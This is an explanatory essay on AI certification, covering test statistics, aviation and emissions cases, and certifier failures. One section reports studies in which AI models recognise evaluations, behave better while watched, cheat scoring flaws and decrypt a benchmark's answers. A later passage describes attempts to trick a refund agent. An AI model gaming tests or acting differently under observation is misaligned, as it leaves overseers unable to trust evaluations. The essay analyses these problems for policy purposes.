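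*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* test runs without failing, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, for example, that bound is about 1 in 100. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length.

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years. To show by testing alone that a system meets the requirement, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 342 years of flying day and night.

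To show that an AI system has fewer than one serious failure in a million tasks, a developer has to run it on three million tasks without a serious failure. Running that many is practical because the developer can use thousands of copies at once, but someone has to decide whether each task went wrong. If an expert needs ten minutes per task, checking them all takes 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks. Even a system that meets the target could have nearly 100 serious failures a day if it performs 100 million tasks a day.

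### A limit known since 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single test unit would take 1,141,550 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 units tested together would take 114 years.

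Engineers could try to save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As engineers removed the first six bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

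Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions give. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But some inputs are hard for every team, so the versions often fail on the same ones. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving that the versions rarely fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. The same doubt applies when an AI developer uses one model to check another, especially if both were trained on similar data.

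Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no other information, they put the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

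The developer's record is one possible source of evidence. But if all ten of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and a 1 in 12 chance of not meeting it is far too high for a life-critical system. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Frontier AI developers release new models because the new models can do things the old ones could not.

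Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in crashes per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving. The table shows how much failure-free testing each claim requires. The flight, injury and AI figures are calculated with the rule of three.

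| Claim | Testing without a failure | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft for 342 years |
| No more road deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles | 100 cars for 12.5 years |
| No more reported road injuries than human drivers | 3.9 million miles | 100 cars for about 65 days |
| Under 1 serious AI failure per million tasks | 3 million tasks | Nearly 280 working years of checking, at 10 minutes a task |

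The cars in this calculation drive around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so a useful estimate takes much longer. If the cars' death rate is similar to that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with 100 cars. A lower death rate would take even longer to measure with the same precision.

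### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match real use and that the system doesn't change. None of these assumptions holds well for AI, so the upper bound on the failure rate should usually be higher than 3/*n*.

A million test questions generated from 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, because a model that handles one variant of a template will usually handle the others. AI agents that work together can also pass a mistake or a bad plan to one another, so several can fail at once.

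Tests are hard to match to real use because users bring tasks that no tester imagined. Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't pick inputs at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a billion. Random testing would almost certainly miss this, but an attacker who finds the right wording can use it every time and share it with others. The rule of three therefore can't bound the risk of deliberate misuse.

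Developers also retrain models and change their instructions, tools and safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long period without failures. Retraining an AI model to remove one fault can change many other behaviours, so strictly speaking the count of runs without failures starts again from zero.

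### How aviation certifies software anyway

Airliners have relied on software for decades, although nobody has tested it for billions of hours. Regulators made this possible by not requiring a failure rate for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the target of one failure in a billion hours excludes software faults. Manufacturers instead follow a standard, DO-178C, for developing and checking the code.

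The process starts with an analysis of what would happen if each function failed. Software that could cause a crash gets level A, the strictest, while software that could cause only a minor problem gets level D. The engineers then write exactly what the software must do. They link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, so a reviewer can spot untested requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Stricter levels require tests that exercise the code's structure more thoroughly. For level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can affect the result.

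Engineers also design the aircraft so that no single failure should be catastrophic, for example by installing several computers and sensors. On the 737 MAX, they misjudged the danger and let MCAS, an automated flight-control function, rely on a single sensor, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

None of this gives a failure rate. The standard offers no guidance on predicting one from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A level A approval shows that the developers worked with great care, and the good safety record of airliners suggests that such care works. But this record took millions of flights to build, and it applies only to software that resembles what has already flown.

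Littlewood and Strigini list two practices that help engineers trust a new design: changing as little as possible from the last one and keeping it simple. Frontier AI developers do neither. Mathematical proof can help with small programs, but a proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and it will not reveal anything important that the description omits.

### Neural networks in aircraft

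Neural networks, the technology behind today's frontier AI, learn their behaviour from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this fits poorly with aviation's certification process. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would benefit from a workable route to approval.

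Engineers don't write a complete list of requirements for a neural network, because much of what they want is implicit in the training data. They also can't link a requirement to particular parts of the network, because its behaviour depends on huge numbers of learned values that have no clear individual meaning. Checking that tests have run every part of the code is also useless, because almost every input activates the whole network to some degree. A single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

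Aviation authorities have made some progress, mostly with functions that matter little to safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software falls under level D. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results, and the company and the agency agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

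The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started by writing general guidance. It said it would at first accept only systems that learn before installation from examples with known correct answers, and would exclude software at levels A and B. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that also covers other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The draft also explores advanced automation, which may operate with little or no human intervention. But EASA (2026) still listed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at an event that September.

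A joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. In August 2025 the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed a target of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two highest levels.

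The FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. It wants measurements of the trained network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is sensible because a careful process is weaker evidence when nobody has a long record of what it produces. But the measurements again depend on tests that match real use.

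### Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Tests can also mislead when a product behaves differently during them. In the US laboratory test for exhaust emissions, a car runs on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen programmed many of its diesel cars to detect this test.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) exposed the problem in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, a West Virginia University study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the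 road, so neither the equipment nor diesel technology in general could explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, more than a year after the road tests became public, the company admitted what it had done.

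According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to judge whether a test was under way. It ran the emission controls fully during tests and weakened them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

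More laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. The researchers found the problem by measuring the same pollutants in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. But regulators needed their power to withhold approval to get a confession.

### AI models recognise tests too

AI models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). Given one test and one real interaction, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people.

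*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. After training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

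Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. It probably recognised tests more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

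In early 2026 this problem led Apollo Research, an outside assessor, to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that the model often mentioned being tested, and decided that it could learn little about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments. Apollo's decision was responsible, but a certifier facing a release date would be under pressure to accept weak evidence.

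Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 had recognised a public test of its ability to find information online. On two of the 1,266 questions, the model suspected a test, worked out which one it was, and found and decrypted the answers. This hardly affects the overall score, but it shows that a model may use its knowledge of a test to look up the answers instead of working them out.

The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without any engineer intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors for the people responsible. But if developers train a model on thousands of artificial exercises and reward good behaviour in them, it may learn to behave well in situations that look like exercises. An inspector may then find no separate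 piece of code to remove, and a law against deliberate cheating would not apply. However, a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would otherwise.

AI also lacks an easy equivalent of the road test. A few drives are enough to catch a polluting car because it pollutes on almost every trip. But a model might do something dangerous only once in a million tasks, so an assessor who secretly observed it in real use would again need millions of observations. Assessors can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, and can check whether the model's behaviour changes when they suppress its awareness of the test. Neither method can yet show that the model will behave the same way after release.

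### When the scoring is wrong

Even if a model behaves normally during a test, the test may measure its behavior inaccurately, and small errors matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose an automated scorer checks the three million AI tasks in the earlier example. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless tasks, people will have to investigate about 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the real failures, the developer needs six million tasks to support the same claim.

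SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how flawed scoring can be. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a program checks whether a model's solution works. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having software developers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version and remove those with unclear instructions or unfair checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Despite the earlier screening, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

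The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This can raise scores, while faulty checks lower them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of both errors. OpenAI concluded that the test no longer usefully measured coding ability, after companies had been comparing their models on it for well over a year.

Test results can also depend on how evaluators score cheating. In June 2026, METR published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates vary with how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR does not consider the figures robust.

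To see why the choice matters, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% if METR leaves those attempts out. Depending on the rule, tasks of this length are either within the model's time horizon or beyond it. A certification standard would have to fix the rule before the test, or developers could ask for whichever one lets them pass.

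## What keeps a certificate true after it is issued?

A test describes a product as it was on the day it was tested. Later, parts wear out, makers change suppliers or software, and users find faults the assessor missed. Four mechanisms can keep a certificate accurate: repeat inspections, approval of changes, incident reports, and suspension or withdrawal. A certifier rarely withdraws a certificate unless an inspection or report has revealed a problem, and even then it may hesitate.

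### From an incident to a grounding

Aviation uses all four mechanisms. Airlines must inspect and maintain each aircraft on an approved schedule. Manufacturers need the FAA's approval to change a certified design, and a large enough change requires a new certificate. Under US rules, a change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects its fitness to fly.

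Manufacturers and airlines must also report certain failures to the FAA within days. The agency then considers whether the problem is unsafe and whether other aircraft of the same design are likely to have it. If both are true, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it, or stop flying it.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA barred about 171 similar aircraft from flying until airlines had inspected them. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and the aircraft started returning to service two days later. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

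The FAA was much slower to ground the MAX over MCAS, the flight-control software behind the two fatal crashes. According to the House committee, the agency estimated in December 2018, after the first crash, that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Despite this estimate, it judged that the aircraft could keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months later.

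### The implants that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a CE mark to sell its silicone breast implants in the EU, and it chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to a ruling by France's highest court for civil cases (Cour de cassation, 2023), TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also approved the implant design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil. But PIP had been filling implants with an unauthorised gel since October 2002.

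The auditors visited about once a year and told PIP in advance. They reviewed the quality system and the purchasing department. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV Rheinland never took an implant from the production line to analyse it and never visited NuSil. When PIP's staff heard that an audit was coming, they hid the unauthorised gel and deleted records of its purchase from the company's database.

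However, they didn't falsify the records of NuSil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants without buying any NuSil gel. TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and might have had gel in stock. That could explain why auditors missed a small shortfall, but they should have asked about a whole year without purchases. Auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit.

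Incident reports about PIP's devices did not expose the fraud for years either. According to *Situation update of the controls regarding the poly implant prothèse company* (2020), a summary from the French medicines regulator ANSM, they raised no significant alert between 2002 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland also didn't forward its annual audit reports to the regulator. In 2009 the regulator noticed a rise in incident reports, a surgeon raised concerns and someone denounced the company. Inspectors visited PIP in March 2010 and discovered the fraud.

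According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, one inspector later testified that PIP had hidden it well and that he might not have found it without photographs. This partly supports TÜV Rheinland's defence. But its auditors had more than five years to notice the missing purchases, and a single call to NuSil would have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

### What the certifier owed the patients

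The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. The court left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages from a certifier, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* explains.

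This rule could reward a certifier for not looking, because a certifier that examines very little will find little evidence. The French courts eventually limited that problem by treating the purchasing records as evidence that the auditors should have acted on. It took them many years:

- **2013:** The Toulon court held TÜV Rheinland liable.
- **2015:** An appeal court cleared it, so hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The company maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.
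- **2018:** The Cour de cassation overturned that decision. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), it ruled that the certifier should have investigated further, since its subcontractor said it had checked the records of raw materials.
- **2021:** Two appeal courts held the company liable in separate cases. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) concluded that unannounced checks would have exposed the fraud.
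- **2023:** The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in both cases, but told lower courts to reconsider the period for which the company owed damages. In one case, the appeal court had counted implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.
- **2026:** In January the Toulon court set final damages of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Earlier payments had been advances, and the women's lawyer expects more rulings over the next two years.

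In its second 2023 ruling, the Cour de cassation also criticised auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary for playing down PIP's departures from its approved quality system, recommending that the certification be kept and growing steadily closer to the company. The court allowed claims from people outside the EU, because the CE mark inspires trust there too.

These rulings give certifiers a reason to investigate suspicious records, but liability is a weak substitute for frequent checks. The first final awards came almost 16 years after the fraud came to light, and a manager deciding whether to pay for an extra inspection may not expect to still work at the certifier when it has to pay damages.

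In a 2013 recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, the European Commission noted that there was no established practice for unannounced audits of device makers. EU law now requires at least one every five years. A fraud could still continue for a long time between audits, and the unannounced re-checks that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest were far more frequent.

### A dam declared stable

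On 25 January 2019, a waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable.

The assessors apparently knew about the danger. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, TÜV SÜD's subsidiary reported drainage problems in March 2018, but its recommendations had little effect. During an inspection, TÜV SÜD's employees found that the dam did not reach the required stability factor. They used a new and faulty calculation method instead of refusing to issue the declaration.

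The centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit* describes an allegation that TÜV SÜD certified the dam to avoid losing Vale as a client. Both companies deny that senior officials knew it was unsafe. If the allegation is true, the assessors had already found the problem and needed to be able to report it without losing business, so more inspections would not have helped.

The proceedings against TÜV SÜD and its employees are still under way:

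- **The criminal case in Brazil** opened in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). The accused include four TÜV SÜD employees, and hearings are due to run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury, Agência Brasil (2026) reports. In April 2026 a higher court reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, which brought the number of accused to 16, according to *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*.
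- **The criminal investigation in Germany** should end in late 2026 or early 2027, according to prosecutors in Munich.
- **The civil case in Munich** involves about 1,400 claimants seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm, reports in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that the court plans to hear technical experts and witnesses.

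### How browsers punish bad certifiers

Website certificates show that withdrawal can work much faster. When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser checks a certificate showing that the site controls the address it uses. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and website owners choose their authority and often pay it. But browser makers such as Google, Mozilla and Apple decide which authorities to trust. If a browser stops trusting an authority, its users see a security warning when they visit sites with that authority's certificates, so the authority's customers leave.

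In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates, including one for Google's websites that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. In late August, a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

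That warning worked only because Google had given its browser special information about its own sites. Engineers at Google then developed a system, Certificate Transparency, that lets any site owner look for false certificates:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, a promise to publish the certificate.
3. Chrome and several other browsers reject certificates that don't have such receipts.
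4. The owner of a website searches the logs for certificates in its name. If it finds one that it never requested, something has gone wrong.

A log operator can't secretly remove an entry. The log has a short digital fingerprint calculated from all its entries, so deleting or changing one would produce a fingerprint that no longer matches earlier copies.

In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for its own address that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had created it during internal testing. In January 2017 an outside researcher found more faulty Symantec certificates in the logs. Later that year Google announced plans to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024 Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another established authority, after repeated compliance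 failures.

Detection is fast because the certificates are public and the criterion is simple. A site owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot one it didn't request without a laboratory or access to the certificate authority's offices. Punishment is fast because browser makers can withdraw trust from an authority through a software update. They don't depend on authorities for fees, and their own users are at risk if they do nothing. Website owners can also get a replacement certificate within minutes, often for free.

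Certificates also expire, so a faulty one doesn't last long even if nobody notices it. Since March 2026, new certificates have been valid for at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

But size still protects an authority. So many websites used Symantec's certificates that Chrome took until October 2018 to stop trusting them completely. The system also gives a few browser makers great power over other companies, and Google now runs its own certificate authority. The certificates also have a very narrow scope, since a criminal can get a valid one for a fraudulent website he controls.

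### AI systems that change every week

AI developers could keep a public log like those used for website certificates. They would add a digital fingerprint of the new version each time they changed a model or its instructions, tools or safeguards. An assessor with inside access could then check whether the version in use was the one it had tested. But while a website owner can recognise a false certificate immediately, a fingerprint would show only that something had changed, not whether the new model was dangerous.

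Someone therefore has to decide which changes need a new assessment. There are at least three ways to do this.

**Regulators can approve changes in advance.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

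Suppose a program looks for tumours on lung scans, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might allow the maker to release a new version only if it finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. This works well for a program with one job, because its maker can say in advance what will change and how to measure the result. Developers of general-purpose models often can't do that, since training a model to write better code, for example, may also make it better at hacking.

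**Developers can compare a new model with an old one.** The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model also can't score meaningfully higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities or have other known differences that would increase the risk. If it qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk.

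This saves experts' time for models that are really new. However, the developer makes the comparison and has an interest in finding its models similar. The 737 MAX shows the risk, because its dangerous part was one of its differences from earlier 737s. Low scores can also mislead if a model recognises the test.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would periodically review slow-changing matters such as a company's safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to continuously monitor fast-changing systems.

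With this approach, nobody has to predict every change, and the certificate doesn't stay valid just because the certifier is slow to act. But auditors would have to choose the assumptions carefully. If any new line in a model's instructions voided the certificate, it would lapse every week and customers would soon ignore the lapses. If the assumptions were too vague, the certificate might never lapse. Someone other than the developer also has to monitor the assumptions, because a developer about to release a product has a reason to overlook a broken one.

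For most AI products, it seems best to allow routine changes under a plan approved in advance, and to suspend the certificate after any change outside the plan until an assessor has reviewed that change.

### Two updates to the same system

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds of up to $50. An assessor runs 2,000 attempts to trick the agent into paying refunds nobody is owed, and 10 succeed, or one in 200. The shop expects about 10,000 such attempts a month, so it would lose about 50 refunds of $50 each, or $2,500 a month. The assessor considers this acceptable and certifies the agent. The certificate names the model, its tools and the $50 limit.

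The shop then raises the refund limit to $2,000 so that the agent can deal with returned laptops. This changes one number in a settings file and leaves the model as it was. But the same 50 successful attempts would now cost $100,000 a month, and larger refunds would attract more criminals. The update should void the certificate immediately, even though every test of the model would give the same result as before.

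Now suppose the shop redesigns the chat window and gives the agent a new greeting for Christmas. Customers notice this update much more, but the model, the tools and the $50 limit stay the same. Even small changes to instructions can affect a model's behaviour, so software runs the 2,000 attacks again, and 12 succeed. An unchanged agent would usually allow between 4 and 17 successes by chance, so the certificate can remain valid.

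A series of small updates is harder to detect. If each one made the agent 10% easier to trick, the first would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 10 to 11, which the test couldn't distinguish from chance. After 20 such updates, about one attack in 30 would succeed. The software should therefore compare each version with the one the assessor certified, not with last week's version. The certificate should also have an expiry date, in case the test misses a gradual change.

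### Taking an AI system out of use

Withdrawing a certificate protects people only if it changes what happens to the product. Patients with PIP implants needed surgery to remove them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often switch back to the last certified version within hours, if it kept a copy and that version is still safe. It can also turn off a dangerous tool while the rest of the system keeps running. But if it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

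Certifiers may also face the problem that browsers had with Symantec. If thousands of businesses depend on a model, a certifier will hesitate to withdraw its certificate overnight, and the developer knows this. Businesses could reduce the disruption by keeping a second model ready, as website owners can switch to another authority. The certifier could also start by suspending only the riskiest uses. Prompt suspension matters even more if the law gives certified developers some protection from lawsuits, because the developer would keep that protection even when the certificate was too outdated to protect the public.

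## Why would a company seek a certificate?

Losing a certificate hurts a company only if the certificate was worth something to it. In a voluntary scheme, a company will usually apply if it expects to gain more than it spends on the fee, the paperwork and any changes to its product. The gain may come from insurers, business customers, shoppers or government purchasers. A law can also require a company to have a certificate before it enters a market. These pressures affect many ordinary AI products, but it is much less clear that they affect the most dangerous work of frontier developers.

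### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the certifier in the toaster example, began with insurers, who lost money when products were dangerous. According to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, Chicago's fire insurers were worried about electrical fires at the 1893 World's Fair and asked an inspector, William Henry Merrill, for help. He set up a one-room laboratory with $350 of equipment and the support of two insurance associations.

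Merrill signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. It covered an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it would neither burn nor absorb water. The paper didn't burn, but it absorbed water, so it was unsuitable as electrical insulation. In 1898 the laboratory published its first list of approved fittings. Under its 1901 charter, it made contracts with manufacturers to test their appliances and recommended the results to insurers.

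Suppose each shop an insurer covers has a 1 in 200 chance of an electrical fire in a given year, and an average fire costs the insurer $20,000. The insurer then expects to pay $100 per shop each year. If certified wiring halves the risk, the insurer saves $50 per shop, so it can offer a $30 discount for certified wiring and keep the other $20. Shopkeepers then ask for certified wiring, even if they know nothing about wiring, and manufacturers pay for tests to keep their customers.

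UL seems to have been strict. Manufacturers introduced an electric iron in 1912, but early models often started fires, and UL didn't list one until 1926. It also began regular factory inspections in 1905 and had inspectors in 67 cities two years later. However, Wernick's account draws on UL's own centennial book and doesn't compare fires from certified and uncertified products.

About 22 years after Merrill founded UL, manufacturers' fees covered its costs and the insurers stopped supporting it directly. UL then had a conflict of interest, because it was paid by the companies whose products it tested. But insurers still relied on its mark, and their claims records showed them which products caused fires. Visitors to a website with a worthless privacy seal had no such records.

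American car insurers have kept funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Carmakers want good ratings for their advertising, but the institute doesn't depend on carmakers for money.

Insurers can also refuse to cover uncertified products. In the early 1920s UL issued airworthiness certificates to 35 aircraft, and owners needed one to get insurance. The federal government later took over responsibility for air safety. For many other products, local authorities or OSHA now require tests by UL or another laboratory. UL's success therefore doesn't show how much certification insurers could have brought about without legal requirements.

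### Shoppers and purchasing departments

Consumers are a weaker source of demand, even when they say they care. *Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023) describes the first two environmental labels in the United States, both founded in 1989. Polls at the time suggested shoppers would pay more for greener products, but neither label had much success with consumers, and both turned to institutions.

Green Seal spent much of the late 1990s and early 2000s helping companies and public agencies write purchasing policies. Its certification business began to grow quickly only in the late 2000s, when those policies created demand for certification. Each organisation has now certified tens of thousands of products.

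Certification fees can be easier to recover from one large buyer that requires the label than from individual shoppers. In 2018 Green Seal typically charged $3,500 to $10,000 for a first evaluation, and a similar amount each year to keep the label. Suppose a soap maker pays $7,000 a year and earns 50 cents per bottle. To break even, it must sell 14,000 extra bottles a year to shoppers who choose the soap because of the label. One school district that accepts only labeled soap and buys 50,000 bottles could earn the maker $25,000.

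Surveys about AI certificates call for the same caution. Biometric Update reports research cited by BSI in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. The respondents didn't have to pay more for a validated tool or turn down an unvalidated one. BSI's own research found that only 28% of leaders knew what data sources their AI models used, a basic fact about tools their companies already had.

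A large buyer can also use a standard without asking for a certificate. According to Trellis, some manufacturers follow Green Seal's standards without applying for its label, because state and local governments and a green building scheme refer to those standards. This spreads good practice cheaply, but the buyer may have only the manufacturer's word that the product complies.

Sometimes a private company controls access to a market. Visa and Mastercard, for example, require shops that accept their cards to follow a security standard, and a shop that depends on card payments can't easily refuse.

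### When a weaker label appears

If buyers can't tell a strict label from a lax one, makers will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a strict label requires $200,000 of changes to a factory and a lax one requires only a $5,000 fee. If both attract the same customers, the strict label will be chosen only by makers that already meet its standard or care about it for other reasons.

Environmental groups and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify forests. The American paper industry's trade association soon started a rival scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which at first let companies report on their own compliance. It later added outside audits and became independent of the association, so competition between labels doesn't always lower standards. Pressure from critics and large buyers probably contributed to these changes.

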